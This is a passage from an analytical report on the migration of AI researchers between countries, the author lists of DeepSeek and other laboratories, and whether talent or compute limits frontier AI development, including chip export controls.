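Some evidence suggests that Zeki's most recent figures rise over time. By April 2025, departures from the United States had caught up with arrivals in Zeki's data, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*, which would put net flow near zero. But the 80 percent fall reported in the 2026 AI Index implies that the country was gaining about 130 people a month in 2024. Late updates or the change in Zeki's sample could explain the difference. Either way, the figure of 26 for 2025 may also change.

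Zeki's forecasts from that time have fared badly so far. In *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025), Zeki Data predicted that in 2025 the United States would stop being the top destination for AI talent and that India would become "a consumer, not a provider". In Zeki's own figures for 2025, the United States still had the largest net gain of the 21 countries and India the largest net loss.

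### Following each graduating year separately

Another kind of right-censoring affects recent graduates even when every profile is up to date. Many researchers who earn doctorates abroad return home only after a postdoc or a first company job. Among Chinese researchers, the typical delay is 7 to 10 years, according to China AI Atlas. Someone who graduated in 2024 and still works in Boston may have settled there or may be a few years from leaving.

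The problem is worse when the number of graduates grows quickly. China AI Atlas estimated each researcher's graduation year and found 164 people in the class of 2015 and 1,480 in the class of 2025. Suppose 150 Chinese students finish doctorates abroad in 2015 and 1,500 in 2025, and half of each group goes home after exactly eight years. At the end of 2025, 75 people from the first class have returned and nobody from the second. A snapshot of all 1,650 would give a return rate of 4.5 percent, although the true rate for both classes is 50 percent.

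An analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing graduating classes the same number of years after their doctorates, rather than on the same date. For example, the class of 2015 in 2020 can be compared with the class of 2020 in 2025. If a larger share of the later class has returned home by the fifth year, behaviour has changed.

Analysts can also combine the classes with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for right-censored data. Stanford HAI uses it in the AI Index to measure how long patents wait for their first citation, and it would work just as well for researchers waiting to go home:

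share still abroad after t years = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here n₁ is the number of people abroad at the start of the first year after graduation, and d₁ is the number who return during that year. The later terms are defined the same way for later years, but include only people who graduated long enough ago to have reached those years.

For example, suppose 1,000 graduates start abroad and 20 return in the first year. Of the other 980, 580 graduated too recently to have had a second year. Among the remaining 400, another 20 return in the second year. The share still abroad after two years is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1 percent, so 6.9 percent have returned. Dividing the 40 returns by 1,000 gives only 4 percent, because it counts the 580 recent graduates as having stayed abroad through a second year.

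This method works only for the years the data cover. The class of 2025 may go home sooner than earlier classes did, since China now has many more good AI jobs, or later, if American companies offer enough money. The method also can't correct a biased sample. China AI Atlas includes only people who published between 2020 and 2025, so its oldest classes contain only those with unusually long research careers (the class of 2000 has 16 people). If researchers who went back to Chinese universities kept publishing while those who joined American companies stopped, the sample would exaggerate how many returned.

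China AI Atlas also reports that 79 percent of the researchers with Chinese doctorates now work in China. Right-censoring has the opposite effect here, because the class of 2025 alone includes 596 people who trained in China and have had almost no time to leave. The 79 percent is therefore not comparable with a five-year stay rate for foreign graduates in the United States.

### Why the sources disagree about countries

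The table compares the two sets of figures that Stanford HAI published for 2025. The Zeki columns show the monthly averages converted to people per year and divided by each country's stock. The LinkedIn columns show net flow per 10,000 members, taken from two charts in the economy chapter, one ranking countries and the other showing trends since 2021.

| Country | Zeki, people per year | Zeki, share of stock | LinkedIn, ranking chart | LinkedIn, trend chart |
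|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +312 | +0.14% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| United Kingdom | +62 | +0.18% | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Germany | −29 | −0.06% | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| Canada | −85 | −0.27% | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| India | −203 | −0.40% | – | −1.28 |
| United Arab Emirates | +31 | +1.0% | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| Saudi Arabia | +37 | +1.1% | 1.77 | 2.02 |

The two LinkedIn charts both cover 2025 but give different rates for some countries. Canada's rate is nearly 18 times higher in one chart than in the other, while Germany's is six times lower. Ireland is missing from the ranking, although its rate of 2.48 in the trend chart would place it third. The charts may use data from different months, but Stanford HAI doesn't explain the differences. Until it does, the LinkedIn figures are better evidence of whether a country gains or loses people than of how many.

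According to all the sources, the Gulf states are gaining AI talent quickly for their size. But their pools of AI talent are small, with 3,090 people in the United Arab Emirates and 3,430 in Saudi Arabia, so adding about 30 people is a gain of 1 percent. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) counted nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers of all kinds moving to the Emirates, but few of them can have been AI researchers.

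Every source shows India losing talent. Across all fields, BCG counted about 357,000 highly skilled people leaving and 132,000 arriving. Zeki's data suggest that migration from India to the United States fell, while Interface found that the share of American AI professionals with first degrees from India rose from 15.6 percent in 2024 to 19.0 percent in 2025. Many of the additional Indian-trained professionals, however, were probably already in the United States and had moved into AI work or added AI skills to their profiles. For migration alone to cause the rise, Indian-trained newcomers would have had to expand the American AI workforce by about 4.2 percent in a year, but LinkedIn's figures imply a net gain from all countries of only 1.0 to 1.4 percent.

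Germany's loss in the Zeki data, 29 people out of 48,520, is too small to mean much because late profile updates could easily account for it. LinkedIn data show Germany gaining people, perhaps because they include more ordinary engineers. Germany can also expand its workforce without immigration. Interface found that the share of AI professionals in Germany with German first degrees rose from 46 to 49.8 percent in a year.

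Canada is harder to judge because Zeki's data show it losing people, while LinkedIn's show it gaining some or roughly breaking even. Canada takes in many immigrants from countries that Zeki seems to leave out, which would lower its net flow in Zeki's data. It may also be losing researchers to the United States while gaining engineers from elsewhere, which would fit the large share of its computing doctoral graduates who take first jobs across the border.

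Britain has a small net gain in both sources, even though Quinn reports that almost 20 percent of its top AI people, just under 5,000, live in the United States. Many of them may have left years ago, which is compatible with a net gain today. Interface found that, for the first time in years, more AI talent moves from the United States to Europe than the other way. The United States could still have a net gain overall if arrivals from India and other countries outweigh that loss.

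## Who works at the laboratories that build the leading models

Zegart and Johnston (2025) report in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that OpenAI credited only 265 people on its report for o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. Zeki's count of AI authors and inventors in the United States is more than 800 times as large. Companies now build more than 90 percent of notable AI models, according to the latest AI Index (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026), and only a handful train the most capable ones. The staff of those few laboratories may matter more than any national total for predicting where advanced AI will first appear.

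Some of these laboratories were small even after they had built leading models. In 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Both have grown a great deal since. One percent of Zeki's American total is about 2,200 people, twice the two companies' combined staff at the time. Frontier research might stop if that many people left the country from the leading laboratories, but it would hardly suffer if 2,200 engineers left from banks and retailers. The national net flow would be the same in both cases.

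Experienced staff also move between these few employers. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, trace early staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories to Google Brain, and Ben Mann left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic was winning engineers from both companies, while rivals tried to keep theirs with very high pay and strict non-compete clauses. California law voids nearly all such clauses, so they are more likely to restrict an engineer in London than one in San Francisco. Moves between Californian companies can change which laboratory is ahead, but they do not show up in national statistics.

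### How to read an author list

When a laboratory names a model's contributors in its technical report, an analyst can look up their earlier papers and use the institutions listed there to sort the contributors by where they have studied and worked. The advantage over a conference sample is that everyone on the list helped build a leading model.

It is often unclear what part each person credited on a model had in building it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download, listed 197 people on its V3 report in December 2024. Of these, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and 2 had mixed roles, so nearly a quarter did no research or engineering. On the report for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released a month later, only 18 of 194 people were listed as "core contributors". OpenAI's credits for o1 likewise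 listed just over 20 "foundational" researchers, according to Fortune (2025). Counting everyone credited, rather than only these smaller groups, could make either team appear about ten times larger.

Author lists can also leave people out. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors and named another 53 contributors without making them authors, but 40 of those 53 became authors of later papers. Part of the apparent growth in DeepSeek's team may therefore come from giving authorship more generously. The R1 paper exists with two slightly different author lists, and nine names appear on only one of them.

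Several American laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic usually publishes its model reports under the company's name alone. SiliconANGLE noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped disclosing how much data they train on and for how long. DeepSeek's staff are the best documented of any leading laboratory, largely because the company names them.

### DeepSeek's authors

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, collected the names on DeepSeek's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex. They found usable records for 211 people and past affiliations for 201. Hoover published their update in June 2026, which adds the reports on V3.2 and V4.

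| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| Core team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

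The "core team" in the last row consists of the 31 people who contributed to every paper. In the first study, three of them had no known affiliations.

More than half of the authors with a known history had spent their entire recorded careers in China. In the 2025 study, 53 authors had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua. Of the 49 with American experience, 31 had spent only a year there. OpenAlex records the institutions listed on people's papers, not their degrees, so neither study can show how many of DeepSeek's staff hold doctorates.

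The 53.5 percent figure for purely Chinese careers is uncertain because the update has no affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors. The share would be 41 percent if all 85 had worked abroad and 65 percent if none had. The higher end is more plausible. In the first study, authors without affiliations had published very little and were probably junior staff with less time to go abroad.

More seriously, OpenAlex seems to have confused some of DeepSeek's authors with other people. According to Zegart and Johnston, DeepSeek authors had ties to a children's hospital in Boston, a cancer centre in Houston and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. They also say that Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, moved back and forth between China and the United States, but published biographies of Liang describe no such career. He studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in China. The most likely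 explanation is that OpenAlex merged his record with those of researchers who share his name, a problem that also affects larger databases of Chinese authors.

The figures for the core team also suggest errors in the records. The team had 31 members in both counts, and they should be the same people, since anyone who contributed to all seven papers also contributed to the first five. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10. Some of the four may have gone abroad between the counts, but it is at least as likely that OpenAlex added affiliations to their records, correctly or not.

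Merged records would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, so the true share of home-grown authors could be higher. But the catalogue also omits experience that led to no paper, such as a master's degree or an internship in California, which would make the staff look less international. These errors may partly cancel out, but measuring by how much would require checking the careers by hand.

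Merged records could also help explain why the 80 authors with American ties are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. A record that combines two people has more affiliations and more citations than either person alone. The rise in the median citation count from 249 to 681 is also weak evidence that DeepSeek hired more accomplished people, because many of the new citations are to the DeepSeek papers themselves.

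### What DeepSeek shows about home-grown talent

DeepSeek shows that a company can come close to the leading laboratories with a staff trained mostly in China. In its R1 paper, the company reported that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. One such company is enough to show that China can staff a strong laboratory without American universities training most of its people. Even if every author missing from the data had held a post abroad, about two-fifths of all authors would still have no recorded post there.

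DeepSeek is weaker evidence that China could do without foreign training entirely. Only about a third of the core team, who worked on every paper, had purely Chinese careers, compared with just over half of all authors. The share of authors with American ties also rose between the two studies, but the rise may not reflect new hiring at all, because the records of the earlier authors evidently changed. If those records had stayed the same, 31 of the 70 people added, or 44 percent, would have had such ties.

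The Hoover Institution draws two lessons for the United States: China now produces researchers at this level who never pass through America, and American universities train researchers who then leave. In support of the second, the update reports that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. It also reports that most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States returned, and that the length of their stay did not predict whether they would.

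The study includes only people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so it does not support the lesson about retention. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in the United States, 130 of them went home, and 80 of those joined DeepSeek, every DeepSeek author with American training would be a returnee, although only 13 percent of the original group had returned. To measure retention, a study has to start with people in the United States and follow them, as Sheehan and Zhuang did when they found 87 of 100 still there after six years. Thirteen people are also too few to show whether a longer stay makes someone less likely to leave.

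Only 70.3 percent of the mobile contributors to a Chinese company's papers are based in China, which is surprisingly low. Some of the other 29.7 percent may be former interns or people who have since left, but others are probably cases of mistaken identity.

A study of one company cannot show how typical that company is. DeepSeek attracted attention because it succeeded, and researchers would probably not have studied a less successful company with the same kind of staff. Other Chinese laboratories may depend much more on people who trained or worked in the United States.

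### The other laboratories

Evidence on the other leading companies is patchier, and much of it comes from online profiles. The ten universities that supplied the most OpenAI employees are all American, according to Harmonic company data cited in *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025). A second ranking, from the workforce-data firm workforce.ai, puts Stanford well ahead of Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon. It also includes a few foreign universities, according to Briefly's *New ranking*.

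Such rankings cannot show that most of OpenAI's staff are American or trained only in America. If ten American universities each trained 3 percent of the staff and a hundred foreign ones each trained half a percent, the top ten would all be American but would account for only 30 percent of the staff, while the foreign universities would account for half. Many researchers have also studied in two countries. Someone with a first degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Stanford may be counted under either university or both, depending on how the company that collects the profiles treats multiple degrees. The rankings also include employees who are not researchers, such as lawyers and salespeople.

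A leaked list, which Meta has not confirmed, describes 44 people on the company's superintelligence team in 2025. About half came from China and about 75 percent had doctorates, according to NDTV. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* adds that 40 percent had come from OpenAI, 20 percent from DeepMind and 15 percent from Scale, a company that prepares training data. If the list is genuine, three-quarters of the team came from these three companies.

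The Chinese share of Meta's team is not clearly unusual. MacroPolo put the average Chinese share at American institutions at 38 percent in 2022, and in a random group of 44 drawn at that rate, the share could plausibly reach 50 percent by chance. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research.

Sheehan's own sample shows more systematically where such people work, although it includes universities as well as laboratories. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 41 people in the sample were at American companies in 2025, and that more than half of them worked for one of seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Others had joined leading American AI start-ups.

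Companies' legal filings give reliable information about headquarters but less about where researchers work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists its main office in San Francisco and its state of incorporation as Delaware, but neither location shows where all its staff work. OpenAI also has its headquarters in San Francisco, and Meta's are about 30 miles south, so many researchers can change employers without moving. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception among the leading Western laboratories.

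Chinese laboratories also hire people with different kinds of careers. Zhipu has "deep roots" in Tsinghua University, according to its law firm, Linklaters (2026). Tencent chose Yao Shunyu, a returnee who had worked at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. Some employees of Chinese companies work outside China. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle as well as Beijing, and it recruited at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego in 2025, as did Ant Group and Kuaishou, according to KrASIA.

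### Yang Zhilin and the weight of exceptional people

Yang Zhilin finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a doctorate in computer science. There he was lead author on widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known researchers. He then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, according to Sheehan and Zhuang.

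Yang is one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China. A stay rate gives all ten equal weight, so if a few researchers matter far more than the rest, a country could keep nearly everyone and still lose much of its talent.

With the same stay rate, the output a country loses could depend heavily on whether one person leaves. Suppose 13 of 100 researchers leave, for a stay rate of 87 percent. If all 100 contribute equally, the country loses 13 percent of their combined output. If one of them contributes as much as 50 of the others, the loss is 9 percent (13 out of 149) when that person stays and 42 percent (62 out of 149) when that person is among the 13 who leave.

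The returnees seem to have been unusually influential. Two of the ten founded companies and two took leading roles at large technology companies. Of the 87 who stayed in the United States, three founded companies, or about 3 percent compared with 20 percent of the returnees. But the groups are so small that a difference at least this large in the returnees' favour would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The difference may also reflect opportunity more than ability, since a researcher who could already have a senior post at Google had less reason to start a company than one returning to a country where the industry was still taking shape.

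Employers behave as though individual researchers matter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew up a list of the most-cited AI researchers, interviewed candidates himself and offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*. More than a dozen OpenAI employees joined Meta within two months. They included Shengjia Zhao, a key researcher on o1, who became the new laboratory's chief scientist, Fortune reported. The offers reflect what Meta expected to gain, which may be more than it got. Meta may also have been paying for knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. That knowledge is valuable while it remains secret, and many capable members of the same team would have it.

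Typical researchers at DeepSeek and OpenAI had fairly similar citation counts, but DeepSeek had far fewer very highly cited researchers. OpenAI's 265 authors had a median of 338 citations, but a few people with enormous counts raised the average to 4,403. DeepSeek's authors had a median of 249 and an average of 1,059. Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published and more consistently cited than their counterparts at OpenAI. That conclusion rests partly on an unfair comparison between DeepSeek's core team, whose median was 501, and everyone on OpenAI's list.

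DeepSeek produced a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1 within months of its release, with fewer famous scientists. That is evidence that a laboratory can compete without many of them. It is weaker evidence about which laboratories will make new advances first, since OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, and repeating a result usually takes less originality than finding it. Citations are also a poor measure of the skills that matter most in a large training run.

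Yang's importance to China also depends on what would have happened without him. Moonshot might never have existed, or might have been much less successful. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were also building strong models, so China would still have had several capable laboratories. American start-ups that build on Kimi also use Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggests that one can replace the other for many purposes. An exceptional person can therefore be decisive for a company but make much less difference to a country that has several good ones. Such a person would matter most to a country that is in a close race with another, or that has only one serious laboratory.

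The examples are also biased toward success. People tell Yang's story because Moonshot succeeded. Researchers who went home and founded companies that failed, or who turned down a chance to found one, rarely appear in articles about talent. The sample of 100 avoids some of this bias because Sheehan and Zhuang followed everyone in it, but it includes only ten returnees, so one different career would change the results considerably.

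Founders like Yang have influence mainly because they decide what many other people work on. Anthropic has made that influence explicit in its shareholder voting, where it says its seven co-founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. But founders still need staff, and Yang could build Moonshot in China because Chinese universities were already training many AI researchers and engineers. In a country that trained few, he would have had to persuade much of his staff to move there.

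## How much researchers matter compared with computing power and money

Moonshot needed chips as well as staff. If a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more or better researchers, where researchers work is a good guide to where advanced AI will appear. If it can't, its researchers will spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and the places with the most chips are the better guide.

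### Researchers and compute in one formula

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs, research labour and the compute available for research:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, which determines how fast a laboratory's algorithms improve. K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, a number between 0 and 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. The elasticity is called "constant" because σ stays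 the same however much of each input the laboratory has.

When σ is extremely large, researchers and compute are perfect substitutes, and only their weighted total matters. When σ is 0, they are perfect complements, and the scarcer input limits output. When σ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose country A has 1 unit of each input, while country B has 1.3 units of researchers and 0.15 units of compute. A's output is 1 whatever the elasticity. With equal weights (γ = 0.5), B's output is:

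- 0.73 if the inputs are perfect substitutes (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1.3)
- 0.44 if the elasticity is 1 (√(0.15 × 1.3))
- 0.27 if the elasticity is 0.5 (1 ÷ (0.5/0.15 + 0.5/1.3))

The elasticity also determines what B gains from expanding either input.

| Elasticity | B's output now | With twice the researchers | With twice the compute | Researchers B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.73 | 1.38 | 0.80 | 1.85 |
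| 1 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.49 | No number is enough |

In the last row, B's output stays below 0.30 however many researchers it has, so a talent policy would be nearly useless to B. In the first row, such a policy would put B ahead.

The equal weights are also an assumption. When the elasticity is 1, the weights equal each input's share of costs. The Council of Economic Advisers put labour at 29 to 49 percent of spending on frontier models. If the rest is spent on compute, B's output would be between 0.28 and 0.43 instead of 0.44.

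Compute also matters outside this formula, because a laboratory needs it to train the finished model. If B copied all of A's algorithms, it would still have only 15% as much compute as A to run them on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for experiments, compute for running AI systems that help with research, and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data.

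### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute using annual data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in all. They compared compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. That relative price rose sharply over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute could replace each other fairly easily.

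But larger models need larger experiments. If the price of compute falls tenfold while the leading models come to need a hundred times more of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as companies do with something they can't replace. The second estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements.

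Country B would have 62% of country A's output under the first estimate but only 15% under the second, assuming both countries experiment on models of the same size.

Neither estimate is reliable. No laboratory in the sample publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" because of it. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which probably explains much of the equation's excellent fit. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

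The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include values well below 1. Adding the size of the companies' models to the equation also changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

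The two versions differ in how much a researcher can learn from a small experiment. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, a clever team with few chips can test most of its ideas. If many ideas work only at small scale, the team has to pay for large runs to find out which ones. Laboratories rely heavily on small experiments, which makes it hard to believe that researchers and compute are perfect complements, but they also keep buying enormous amounts of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a later review, still calls the evidence on the compute bottleneck mixed.

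### The case for talent

Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers did not regard compute as their main problem. In June and July 2022 (*Compute Survey 2022*), CSET asked more than 400 of them what limited their work, and more named talent than compute as important to a project's success. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analysed more than 500 responses from the same survey and found that academics and company researchers mostly gave similar answers.

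The survey is weak evidence about the most advanced AI because it covers the whole field. Musser, its lead author, argued at the time that policy should suit AI in general rather than "a few important but anomalous language models", but those few models are the ones that matter for predicting who will build transformative AI. The survey also found, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that the researchers most eager for more compute already used more than their peers. Because frontier laboratories use the most compute, this finding hints that their models are different.

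CSET also believed at the time that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has since grown 3.3-fold a year, or about 36-fold in three years.

The companies that Amy Zegart and Matt Sheehan have studied provide better evidence that talent matters. DeepSeek, whose staff trained mostly in China, and Moonshot, founded by a returnee, both built models nearly as capable as American ones with far less training compute. The figures below are from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train each model and combines many benchmarks into a single capability score.

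| Model | Company and country | Released | Training compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

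xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek for a model with about the same score. OpenAI beat Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of its compute, so the differences aren't simply national. Some laboratories get far more out of their chips than others, and the skill of their researchers is an obvious reason.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the case for talent. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. R1 is a reasoning model, which shifts some of the computation from training to use, and the Grok 3 in the table was an early version. The figures also omit experiments done before the final training run. Moonshot also started later, so some of Kimi's efficiency comes from methods that others had already paid to discover.

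The supply of compute also depends on talent, and the Council of Economic Advisers includes the people who design advanced chips and run data centres in its definition of AI talent. A country with enough good engineers might therefore produce its own compute in the long run. But that would take skills in chip design and manufacturing, which a count of machine learning doctorates doesn't measure, and China's experience suggests that it would be slow.

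### The case for compute and capital

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as the American company Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). It makes fewer chips, and each one is weaker. US export controls block the most direct ways to catch up. In a longer version of the analysis, Epoch AI expects the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component every leading AI chip needs, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will make in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

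In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye found evidence of the shortage in satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. Drifting vapour and blurred fan blades helped show which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the racks.

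The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a common unit. That is around 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

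China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data centres of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The gap is little more than two to one in power but 25 to one in chip output, which suggests that chips are the tighter limit.

Money does not appear in the production function because it buys both inputs, researchers and computing power. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to a summary of the AI Index by Caixin Global (2026). Private investment is a poor measure for comparing the United States and China because Chinese state funds and the profits of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also pay for AI. Capital helps American laboratories more because they can spend it on the best chips as well as on people. It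 also makes the effects of talent and computing power harder to separate. Researchers who want to run large experiments move to companies that can pay for them, so a country may have strong researchers partly because it has chips.

Chinese companies have got round the chip shortage by renting computing power in foreign data centres. This amounts to about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Cottier and Bye put Huawei's total sales of the 910C up to March 2026 at 907,000 chips, equal to about 690,000 H100s. Counting only Chinese-made chips therefore exaggerates China's disadvantage in computing power.

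In November 2026 the US government moved to close this route. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said that companies should not be able to escape existing chip restrictions by computing remotely in other countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned customers. The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, whereas Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

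Because the rule goes by headquarters, it treats ByteDance as Chinese wherever its researchers work.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This forecast is a rough test of how well researchers can replace compute, since the same researchers would produce major releases at half the current rate or less. With equal weights in the production function, a fall of exactly half means losing two-thirds of all compute if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and three-quarters if it is 1. If researchers and compute were perfect substitutes, Moonshot would have to lose every chip it uses, including those in China. The forecast therefore suggests that its researchers cannot easily make up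 for missing chips. However, it comes from unnamed sources, and releases depend on compute for the final training run as well as for research.

The Council on Foreign Relations may have overstated the case for compute when it argued that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. If Huawei now produces a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would take it to four times Nvidia's present output, so the claim holds only if Nvidia grows more than eightfold or Huawei's starting output was much lower than that. The Council's other main claim is more plausible. It estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, a US decision on chip sales could affect China's computing power more than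 years of work by Chinese engineers.

### Papers, researchers and notable models

Researchers alone do not explain which country produces the most notable AI models. China leads the United States in AI publications, citations and patents, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese universities also trained more than half of recent NeurIPS authors. Yet American institutions produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 30 from Chinese institutions and 5 from South Korean ones.

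These totals come from a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, which includes models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, regardless of where the chips are located or where the researchers come from. A model with authors in two countries counts once for each, as in a full count of conference papers.

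The rule is hard to apply to companies that hide their author lists, and Britain's total depends heavily on how such companies are counted. Google, which includes DeepMind in this dataset, had 12 notable models in 2025. Epoch AI's capability data list DeepMind's models under both the United States and Britain, but Stanford HAI's chart gives Britain only one notable model. Stanford HAI seems to have counted nearly all of Google's models for the United States alone. Counting every DeepMind model for both countries could make Britain the third-largest producer.

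A few companies also have a large effect on the national totals. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models. Without them the United States would have had 31, one more than China, whose total includes 11 from Alibaba. OpenAI releases several versions of a model each year, which adds to the American lead. A small model also counts as much as the strongest one of the year.

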